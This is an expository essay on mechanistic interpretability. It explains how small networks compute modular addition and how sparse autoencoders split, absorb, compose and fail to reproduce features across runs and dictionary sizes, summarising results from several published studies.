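cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*)

The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. But the network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five counted equally, the wrong answer's total would be about 1.4, against 5 for the right answer.

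The evidence for this procedure is strong. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, and removing all the others made it slightly better. Nanda and colleagues also approximated 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that contain products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3%.

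The identities require multiplying a number that depends on *a* by a number that depends on *b*. Attention can do some of this, because it multiplies one quantity by another, and two of the heads computed approximate products. But a ReLU neuron never multiplies one input by another. Nanda and colleagues checked the neurons' output on every pair of inputs and found that it matched the products, but they did not show how the neurons produce them. They could answer their own question, how grokking happens, without that explanation. By tracking the five frequencies during training, they showed that the general procedure formed gradually, well before the network's accuracy on new pairs jumped.

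### From products to integrals

Lawrence Chan, one of Nanda's co-authors, later guessed how the neurons might multiply, after studying other small networks. The product of two numbers is a difference between squares:

*xy* = (*x*+*y*)²/4 − (*x*−*y*)²/4

ReLU neurons can approximate *z*² because each one adds a bend to a line, and a line with enough bends looks like a parabola. The sum ReLU(*z*) + ReLU(−*z*) + 2ReLU(*z*−1) + 2ReLU(−*z*−1) equals *z*² at every whole number from −2 to 2 and is never off by more than 0.25 in between. Using it for both squares gives 0.55 for 0.9 × 0.6 instead of 0.54. Chan's guess would explain multiplication in terms of addition and ReLU, operations that everyone in the field accepts. But it assumed that multiplication was the right description of what the neurons were doing.

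Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, with Chan among the authors, found something else. They studied a slightly different network, which adds modulo 59 and has constant attention, so that the neurons receive the average of the points for *a* and *b*. With *w* now equal to 2π*k*/59, the first coordinate of the average is

(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*))/2 = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) · cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2)

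The second coordinate is the same except that the last cosine becomes a sine. The average therefore encodes half the angle for *a* + *b*, and the neurons have to double it. Earlier researchers had tried every input and confirmed that the neurons do this. They had named the procedure the "pizza" algorithm, in contrast to the "clock" of Nanda and colleagues.

Yip and colleagues worked out how the doubling happens. Each neuron responds most strongly at one particular angle. If *x* and *y* are the cosine and sine of an angle, for example, the neuron that computes ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253) peaks at −65°. They describe the position of the peak by a number φ, the neuron's phase. They found that a neuron with phase φ contributes to the score of answer *c* in proportion to cos(*wc* + 2φ). The phases are spread around the whole circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

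∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Each neuron acts like a rectangle in the textbook method of estimating the area under a curve. For example, when *a* + *b* and *c* are both 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight neurons with evenly spaced phases give an estimate of 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693. In the trained network, the error was between 3% and 5% at each of its four main frequencies.

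Yip and colleagues looked for a lower-level explanation even though the formula already matched the network on every input. They measure understanding by how much work it takes to verify what a network does. Trying every input takes the most work possible, so by this measure it shows no understanding of the neurons. It is also impossible for larger networks, and they wanted explanations that could support guarantees about worst cases. A smaller reason was an anomaly: the network's scores fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, although its neurons seemed to be running the pizza algorithm. They traced this to a weaker response in most neurons at twice the main frequency. This response helps when *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle and their average is close to zero.

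The integral allows a check that takes much less computation. The curve being integrated never has a slope greater than 2, so the error of each rectangle can't exceed an amount that depends on its width and position. Adding up these amounts takes one pass through the neurons and covers all inputs at once. The resulting bound on the error was between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency. This is better than the 100% error of a layer that always outputs zero, but far above the true error of 3% to 5%. The neurons' rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and many of the errors cancel. Yip and colleagues say they don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. They also take the trained frequencies and phases as given. They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks and found the integral pattern in most of them.

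They had reached addition, multiplication by fixed weights, and ReLU, but they also explained how hundreds of neurons work together. They studied a different network, so they did not strictly show that Nanda and colleagues' neurons compute an integral.

### Work since 2024

The most important revision goes in the opposite direction, towards a coarser description. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

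In the networks, each neuron narrows down the answer in a similar way. With a modulus of 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to 0, 6 and 12, because each step of 6 goes exactly once around the circle. With a modulus of 67, a step of 6 goes almost once around, so the responses are nearly the same. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups of numbers, and the right answer is the number that all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues found that this description fits networks with one to four layers. They deliberately leave out how the weights compute the activations, because those details differ between networks that run the same algorithm.

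*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* makes a similar claim, and recommends studying the shape of a network's representations as a whole, not only its individual features. Other researchers still end their explanations at products of sines and cosines. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a network that receives images standing for *a* and *b* and generates the image for their sum. The network's attention layer contains the separate sines and cosines, and the next layer contains their products.

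*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) extends the neuron-level mathematics. Its proof allows each neuron to have one phase for *a* and another for *b*, as long as its output phase is their sum. If the phases are random, the probability that such a network gives the right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. When both input phases equal φ, the output phase is 2φ, as Yip and colleagues found. The proof does not show that training produces such a network. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also examines how training produces the sines and cosines, a question Yip and colleagues had left open.

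Researchers knew the complete arithmetic of these networks from the start, so discovering a lower level can't explain why they stopped at products, integrals or groups of similar numbers. Nanda and colleagues could stop at products to study grokking, while Yip and colleagues had to look inside the neurons to get a guarantee without trying every input. McCracken and colleagues had to ignore the neurons' internal arithmetic to see what different networks had in common. The arithmetic was still useful to all of them as a test, because they could run the network and measure how far a proposed explanation was from what the network computed. Knowing a network's complete arithmetic therefore doesn't tell us where an explanation of it bottoms out.

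## Why features split when a dictionary grows

Researchers could work out the parts of the modular-addition networks by hand because the networks were small and the task was simple. For language models, they usually use an SAE to find candidate parts, and SAEs of different sizes produce different candidates, even for the same activations.

### Base64 and "the"

Bricken and colleagues saw features split in SAEs trained on a one-layer transformer. Their smallest SAE, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The model's tokenizer puts neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit rarely follows a digit token, and the digit latent raises the scores of digits much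 less than the letter latent does. The third latent had no obvious rule. One clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. When Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activated this latent most, they found readable text, which they did not find in the top strings for the other two.

A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose split by subject as the dictionary grew. In the smallest SAE, it raised the scores of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The SAE with 16,384 latents had one version for machine learning texts, which raised the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra and topology, which raised those of "quotient" and "subgroup".

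Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which an SAE with unlimited latents would return. Many of these features would lie close together because they have similar effects on the output, and a small SAE would cover each cluster with one less specific latent. If so, splitting is progress towards a lowest level, and a small dictionary is a summary of a larger one. But the latents did not form a strict tree, because a narrow latent in a large SAE could be related to several latents in a smaller one, as if latents had merged as well as split.

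### Colours and shapes

The training loss gives another explanation, which does not require an idealised set. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect feature composition and illustrates it with a latent for "red triangle".

Suppose every input shows one object, which is red, green or blue and is a triangle, square or circle. The network has six perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each property, and the activation vector is the sum of the two that apply. An SAE could have six latents, one for each property. On a red triangle, two of them are active, each with the value 1, so the reconstruction is exact and the L1 penalty is 2λ.

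An SAE with nine latents could instead have one for each combination of colour and shape. The decoder direction for "red triangle" is then the sum of the red and triangle directions, divided by √2 to give it length 1. On a red triangle only this latent is active, with the value √2, and the reconstruction is exact again. A negative bias in the encoder keeps the latent at zero on red squares and blue triangles. The penalty falls to 1.41λ with no loss in reconstruction, so training favours the combinations once the dictionary has room for them. This would happen even if the network never used "red triangle" for anything.

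If the objects also come in three sizes, there are 27 kinds of object, and the latents can get narrower in stages:

| Latents | What they stand for | Active per object | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Each colour, shape and size | 3 | 3λ |
| 12 | Nine colour-and-shape combinations and three sizes | 2 | 2.41λ |
| 27 | Every combination of colour, shape and size | 1 | 1.73λ |

This pattern is not a tree either, because "red triangle" comes from both "red" and "triangle". The dictionary of 12 could also combine shape with size and leave colour separate, with exactly the same loss.

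A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but its limit on active latents has the same effect. If only one latent may be active, the six separate latents can represent either the colour or the shape, while the nine combination latents can represent both.

Some of what Bricken and colleagues found looks like composition. They noted that small dictionaries often have latents for a token or for a context, while larger ones have latents for a token in a context. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different settings. They also pointed out that the narrower latents raise the scores of different words, but this doesn't show that the network treats each latent as a unit. If one direction raises the scores of nouns and another raises the scores of topological terms, their sum will raise the scores of topological nouns. The base64 latent for readable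 text is harder to explain this way, because it isn't obvious which broader latents it would combine.

### Absorption

The same arithmetic can also damage a general latent. Suppose one direction represents "starts with L" and a perpendicular one represents what is specific to the word "lion". The activation on "lion" is the sum of the two. If each direction has its own latent, both are active and the penalty is 2λ. But the "lion" latent can instead represent the combined direction, with a value of √2, while the "starts with L" latent stays inactive. The penalty on "lion" falls to 1.41λ, and nothing changes on other words. Both arrangements use two latents, so once the dictionary has a "lion" latent, lowering the penalty this way requires no more. The "starts with L" latent now responds to words that start with L, except "lion".

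Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption. They proved that it lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with a more general one. Their proof lets the combined decoder direction be longer than 1, so the penalty falls from 2λ to λ. If the length is fixed at 1, the penalty falls less, but still steadily as absorption increases, to 1.62λ when the specific latent has taken over half of the general direction and 1.41λ when it has taken over all of it.

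In an experiment with four artificial features, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them when they occurred independently. Chanin and colleagues then changed the data so that one feature occurred only when a more common one was present. The latent for the common feature no longer activated on inputs that contained both. When the rarer feature occurred without the common one in 5% of cases, that latent still activated on inputs that contained both, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

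Chanin and colleagues looked for the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, using a spelling task. The prompt lists a few words with their first letters, then a word whose first letter the model has to supply. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to recognise each first letter from the residual stream at that last word. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind published for this model.

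One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words and scored 0.81 on F1, a measure of a classifier's accuracy with a maximum of 1. It was inactive on "short", although the probe recognised the S and the model could spell the word. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main latent's was, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply lowered the model's preference for the letter S, but had almost no effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from the latent. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, and the SAE had stored that information in the latent for the word.

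To measure how often this happens, they first collected the latents that together identify a letter. Sometimes there were several, such as one for capital L and another for lower-case l, which they considered harmless splitting. They then found the words that the probe classified correctly even though none of these latents was active. For each word, they estimated how much the model's answer depended on each active latent. They counted a case of absorption if one latent mattered much more than any other and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. It probably understates the problem because it misses words for which the general latent is only weakened or several latents together absorb the feature. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of the model's 26, because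 by then attention has moved the spelling information to a later token.

Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of SAEs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a wide range of sparsities, and found absorption in every one. They also found it in SAEs they trained on two other language models. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Adjusting size or sparsity reduced it but did not remove it, as we would expect if the sparsity objective is the cause.

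If someone used a latent to detect deception, for example, an exception like "short" would matter more than the average score. The latent could activate correctly on every example the investigator checked and still fail to activate on a common kind of deception that has its own latent.

### Training the same SAE twice

If an SAE were recovering a fixed list of features, two SAEs trained the same way should find roughly the same list. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning (2024)* offered some early support for this, reporting that training was robust to the random seed, which determines the SAE's starting weights.

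Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. Because latents have no natural order, they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other and maximizes the average similarity of the pairs. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

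Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, an average of about 35% of each SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run misses features that a person would recognise.

SAEs trained with the L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies had found that smaller L1 SAEs trained on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their latents. Longer training also increased the overlap, but a larger dictionary reduced it. That reduction is a problem for the conjecture of an idealised set, because SAEs should approach the same list as they grow. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

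A model could still have a fixed list of features. If that list is much longer than either SAE's dictionary, two runs could each find a different part of it. Larger dictionaries would include more of the rare features, and two runs would be less likely to learn the same rare ones. If so, the overlap should rise again once the dictionaries are large enough to hold every feature, but nobody knows how large that is.

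Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each latent would have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable latents accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while the unstable ones contributed little and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But the unstable latents were not just noise, because together they occupied much the same low-dimensional regions of activation space in every run, although each run divided those regions differently.

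For example, suppose activations are spread evenly over a plane. Three decoder directions spaced 120° apart work equally well at any rotation within the plane, so each training run would recover the plane, but its random start would determine the individual directions. In such a region, the subspace is a property of the network, but the latents depend partly on chance in training. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE by pooling the distinct latents from several runs, without losing reconstruction quality.

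### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to remove the incentive for absorption by changing the loss. Their Matryoshka SAE puts the latents in a fixed order and divides them into groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activation alone, the first two groups have to do it together, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up all these reconstruction errors.

This helps because absorption now raises the total loss. Suppose that "starts with L" is in the first group and "lion" is in the second. On the word "lion", the first group can reproduce the "starts with L" direction but not the rest, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the "starts with L" latent were inactive, the first group would return nothing and its error would be 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error, while lowering the full dictionary's penalty by only 0.59λ, or 0.06 when λ is 0.1. Latents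 for combinations also lose their advantage. If the first group contains the six colours and shapes, and these latents have to be active anyway, adding a later latent for "red triangle" does not reduce the penalty.

In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a separate latent for "Lily", but its general latent for female words was still active on "Lily".

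Bussmann and colleagues also compared SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active per token. The absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of otherwise the same design. The Matryoshka SAE used an average of one latent per first letter, while the ordinary one used three. The Matryoshka SAE was also better at isolating single concepts, but it was slightly worse at reconstruction, explaining 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which features to look for, it did no better than other designs.

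Bussmann and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption are therefore artefacts of a short-sighted training objective, not fundamental limits of SAEs. That seems right for absorption, but the new loss removes the old incentive only between groups. If the first group had nine places instead of six, the nine combinations of colour and shape would again have the lowest loss within it. In the Gemma experiments, the researchers chose to end the groups at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Absorption was higher with three groups and slightly lower with ten, but the ten-group SAE preserved the model's predictions less well and its latents were harder to interpret.

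### Setting the sparsity wrongly

The choice of L0, the number of latents active at once, also affects what the latents mean. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that most published SAEs are below it. Researchers had mostly treated L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, in which any sufficiently low value seemed acceptable.

They first used artificial data with five features, of which an average of two were present at a time. The first feature tended to occur with each of the others. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned the features exactly. They then started an SAE from this correct solution and continued training with L0 set to 1.8. The latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended not to occur with the others, their latents took on some of its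 direction with a minus sign.

This happens because an SAE allowed fewer active latents than there are features present can't represent every feature separately, but it can reduce its error by mixing into each latent some of the features that usually occur with it. In a larger artificial example, with 50 features and 11 present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs limited to five active latents. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while one they built from the true features had an error of 4.88. A researcher who ranked SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. Setting L0, the number of active latents, too high also mixed features, but less severely, since many latents still matched true features.

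Low L0 may also explain some of the absorption. Chanin and colleagues showed absorption in a variant of the TopK SAE on artificial data with 12 features. They set L0 to 2, but an average of about 2.14 features were present, based on the frequencies they report.

Nobody knows how many features are present in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect sign, the average similarity between the decoder directions. This similarity increases when latents contain pieces of one another's features, and in the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. The two researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As L0 fell from high values, the similarity began to rise sharply at around 200. SAEs near that point also did best on more than 100 tests of whether a few latents can identify a property of the text. Many SAEs in public use have an L0 below 100.

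### Whether the repairs reach a bottom

Of the two repairs, correcting L0 is closer to a search for a lowest level, because it assumes that a definite number of features is present and tries to match it. That assumption was true of the artificial data, since the experimenters had put the features there. The evidence from language models is less clear. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. In another layer, some latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200 and others more mixed, so the best value may differ from latent to latent. They also fixed the dictionary size in advance, so their method finds the best sparsity for 32,768 latents but doesn't show whether 32,768 is the right number.

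Matryoshka SAEs learn features at several levels of detail in one dictionary, but nothing in their loss makes the narrowest latents indivisible. Meta-SAEs, which decompose the decoder directions of another SAE, explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in those of ordinary SAEs, so the Matryoshka latents still had a good deal in common. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* points out that the nested groups also do not guarantee the same useful latents in different runs or at different sparsities.

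If features had a lowest level, then beyond some dictionary size latents would stop splitting and separate training runs would learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed less as dictionaries grew, and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE can contain both a latent for "starts with L" and a latent for "lion", but an investigator may still not know whether either would split further.

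## Taking dictionary features apart again

Leask and colleagues gave a testable definition of the hoped-for lowest level. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. If a set is unique, two careful analyses of the same network should find the same units. A complete set contains every feature needed to explain the network. Atomic units don't divide into smaller ones. For the coloured shapes discussed earlier, six latents for the separate colours and shapes would be complete and atomic. Nine latents for the combinations would be complete but not atomic, and three latents for the colours alone would be atomic but incomplete.

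Leask and colleagues argue that none of the sparse autoencoders they examined contains a complete set of indivisible features, because the smaller dictionaries leave some features out and the larger ones contain latents that can be decomposed further.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Two SAEs for the same layer of the same network build their reconstructions in the same space, so we can move a latent from one to the other without converting it. Leask and colleagues call this stitching.

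Suppose an activation vector is (2, 1), and a small SAE has only one latent, with the direction (1, 0). It returns (2, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1. A larger SAE has the same latent and another with the direction (0, 1). If we add the (0, 1) latent to the small SAE, it returns (2, 1) and the error falls to 0. If we instead add the larger SAE's copy of (1, 0), the small SAE counts that direction twice, so it returns (4, 0) and the error rises to 5. If we replace the original latent with the copy, the error stays at 1.

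Leask and colleagues used eight SAEs from layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, each with twice as many latents as the one before, from 768 up to 98,304. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They couldn't try every combination of latents, so for each latent in the larger SAE of a pair, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. If this was below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma), they called the latent novel. If it was above, they called it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller SAE already had something like it.

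They could then turn a smaller SAE into the next larger one. They added the novel latents one by one, which increased the number of latents active on each token. Then they grouped latents into small families by linking every pair whose similarity was above the threshold, and replaced the smaller SAE's members of each family with the larger SAE's members. These swaps usually reduced the number of active latents. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four transitions.

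In an earlier account of the work, Bussmann and Leask gave counts for the first transition. Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 were novel, and 628 of those lowered the smaller SAE's error when added alone. The other 879 were reconstruction latents, and 598 of those raised the error. Adding all the novel latents reduced the error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs.

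One of the novel latents responded to the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE, which responded to words like "suggest" and "note", had a similarity of only 0.35. The smaller SAE's average error was 2.70 when the "make sure" latent was inactive and 3.29 when it was active. The larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller SAE was missing something the larger one had.

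This is good evidence that the smallest dictionaries are incomplete, although the line between novel and reconstruction latents is rough. Bussmann and Leask said they chose the 0.7 threshold "somewhat arbitrarily", and 281 of the 879 reconstruction latents lowered the error when added. A latent with a best-match similarity of 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma. At a similarity of 0.7, about half of a direction's squared length lies along its match, so a novel latent just below the threshold is only partly new.

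Differences in the number of active latents also complicate the comparison of errors. An SAE with more active latents can usually reconstruct better, whether or not the added latents represent anything new. When Bussmann and Leask pooled novel latents from several SAEs, a pooled dictionary of about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304, but the pooled dictionaries also had many more latents active at a time. One with 10,485 latents averaged about 110 active, while an ordinary SAE of similar size had 44. The "make sure" comparison avoids most of this problem because it uses the two original SAEs, which had similar numbers of active latents.

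Showing that small dictionaries are incomplete doesn't show that every dictionary must be. Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 latents lowered the average error by 0.50, while doubling it from 49,152 to 98,304 lowered it by only 0.07. The gains might be shrinking because the dictionary is nearly complete, or because an SAE that uses only about 40 latents at a time can't get much closer to the activations. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the very large SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

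Leask and colleagues did less to test uniqueness. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found 30% for Llama 3 8B, but they used a stricter matching rule. Leask and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several latents share a counterpart. Their SAEs were also smaller and used the L1 penalty, both of which make agreement between runs more likely. The 94% is therefore weak evidence that the latents are unique.

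### Decomposing the decoder directions

Some reconstruction latents in a larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one, as if "blue" and "square" had merged into "blue square". To investigate, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which approximates each decoder direction of the original SAE as a weighted sum of a few directions from its own shorter list, called meta-latents. In the ideal case, a latent for "red triangle" would decompose exactly into a meta-latent for "red" and one for "triangle", each with a weight of 0.71.

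A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE, explained 55.47% of the variance in those directions. On average, four meta-latents were active on each direction.

One SAE latent responded to mentions of Albert Einstein. Its decoder direction activated six meta-latents, which represented science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German names and words, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby decomposed into meta-latents for sports, words starting with R, Ireland, and sports leagues. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and, more puzzlingly, Californian cities.

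The six values for Einstein ranged from 0.31 for science to 0.19 for the capital E. If the six meta-latents were perpendicular, they would account for only 37% of the squared length of the Einstein direction. They probably overlap, so the true share may be higher, but the decomposition is far from exact, unlike that of "red triangle".

To check whether the meta-latents had meanings that fit the SAE latents, Leask and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini describe what each SAE latent responds to. For each meta-latent, they then gave the model the descriptions and examples of the SAE latents on which it was active, and had the model describe what these had in common. Finally, they gave the model the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one SAE latent and had it pick that latent's description from five options. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with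 the 20% expected from guessing.

This result shows that the meta-latents carry some information about what a latent means, but the test was fairly easy. The four wrong answers belonged to random latents, so recognising the general topic would often be enough. The latent being tested was also one of those its meta-latents were active on, so it could have influenced their descriptions. This probably helped only a little, because with four meta-latents active per direction, each was active on about 85 of the 49,152 latents on average. More generally, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often get similar automatic interpretability scores whether the transformer has trained or random weights, so a good score from a language model doesn't show that a description captures something the network learned.

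### What the decomposition shows

A rough calculation suggests that the 55% reflects real structure that the decoder directions share, because the meta-SAE would explain much less of a set of random directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would capture about 5% of another random direction's squared length. Training would improve the fit but still leave most of each direction unexplained. Leask and colleagues don't report training a meta-SAE on random directions, which would have been a useful comparison.

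A stricter control would use random directions with the same covariance as the decoder directions, so that they vary more in the same dimensions. These would be easier to approximate than purely random directions, although none would contain a part for "German" or "scientist". The gap between the 55% and this control's result would be better evidence about composition.

Some of the unexplained 45% may be specific to each latent, such as whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Some may be general parts too rare to get a meta-latent. The physics in the Einstein decomposition is mostly about electricity, although Einstein is better known for relativity. A dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents may not have room for a topic that few latents share. The rest may be imprecision in the SAE's directions or in the meta-SAE's sums.

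The percentage also depends on the size of the meta-SAE. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could copy every direction and explain 100% of the variance with one meta-latent active at a time, without decomposing anything. With fewer meta-latents, it has to reuse them across directions. So explaining 55% of the variance doesn't mean that the latents are 55% divisible, and the unexplained part isn't necessarily atomic.

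Indivisible features might still share structure that a meta-SAE could find. Bricken and colleagues suspected that networks place features with similar effects close together. If the features for "Einstein" and "Newton" were both indivisible and had similar directions, a meta-SAE with few meta-latents would use one meta-latent for what they have in common. "Scientist" would then appear to be a part of both, although the network might treat each as a single unit.

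Explaining a high percentage of the variance doesn't show that the pieces are the right ones, either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data with known true features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining around 71% of the variance. Those SAEs worked on activations rather than decoder directions, but the meta-SAE uses the same method and explained less of the variance.

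Leask and colleagues have a better argument that the pieces aren't arbitrary. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size (3,072 latents), which was trained on activations, not on decoder directions. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary SAE and retrained just the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in larger SAEs are combinations of latents in smaller ones.

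This makes it harder to say which dictionary is at the lower level. When a broad latent splits in a larger SAE, the resulting narrow latents look like its parts, but a meta-SAE makes narrow latents look like combinations of broader ones. Some of the same researchers trained another meta-SAE on the directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs. In the SAE with 24,576 latents, a latent for the word "talk" had a single active meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, it split into several latents, including one for "talk" as a noun and one for "talk" at the start of a sentence. Most of these activated the talking meta-latent plus one or two others, such as one for verbs used as nouns.

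We can divide a latent in two ways. We can divide the occasions on which it is active, as when "talk" splits into its grammatical uses, or we can divide its direction into a sum, as when "Einstein" becomes "scientist" and "German". A latent that doesn't divide in one way may still divide in the other. "German" is a more general property that Einstein shares with other people, not a smaller thing inside him as a sodium channel is inside a neuron. To count as a component in the mechanists' sense, the "German" part of the direction would have to do something in the network, such as helping it answer a question about where Einstein was born.

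We can write any direction as a sum of others in many ways, so a decomposition doesn't show that the network computes the pieces separately. A short sum of pieces with readable names is more likely to be useful, but it doesn't show this either. "German", "famous" and "scientist" all apply whenever text mentions Einstein, so an SAE trained to keep few latents active may combine them into one direction. In that case the meta-SAE might undo a combination that the SAE made. Or the network may have a single direction for Einstein, which lies close to the others because text about Einstein resembles text about scientists and Germans.

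Meta-SAEs can also miss information because they add up their pieces only in positive amounts. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) investigates why SAEs can give misleading results on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If a direction points partly away from some concept, a sum of positive amounts can't easily show this, even though it might matter to the network.

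An intervention is a better test, and the team had tried a small one in GPT-2 Small, where the SAE had separate latents for Tokyo and Paris. When they replaced the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, the model put Tokyo in France and Europe, and gave its language as French and its currency as the euro. They then changed only part of the Tokyo direction, removing three meta-latents (for cities, names starting with T, and Japan) and adding one from Paris for features of Romance languages, such as accents. This time the model still gave French and the euro, but put Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

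This suggests that some of the pieces can affect the network separately. But the researchers found the successful edits by trying every combination of the two cities' meta-latents, and they tested only a few cities. After they removed the meta-latent for Japan, the model still put Tokyo in Japan, though by a smaller margin over France. Adding a meta-latent for words containing "-us" was enough to make the model put Tokyo in France, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. If the network built the Tokyo direction from these pieces, we would expect removing "Japan" to affect the country more than adding "-us".

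Leask and colleagues therefore have strong evidence that latents in larger SAEs share parts that a smaller dictionary can describe, but only weak evidence that the network itself uses those parts. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and they don't claim that the meta-latents are canonical. They suggest looking for such units with other methods, or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. They studied only two language models. Some researchers have since argued, based on work with embedding models, that atomic features exist.

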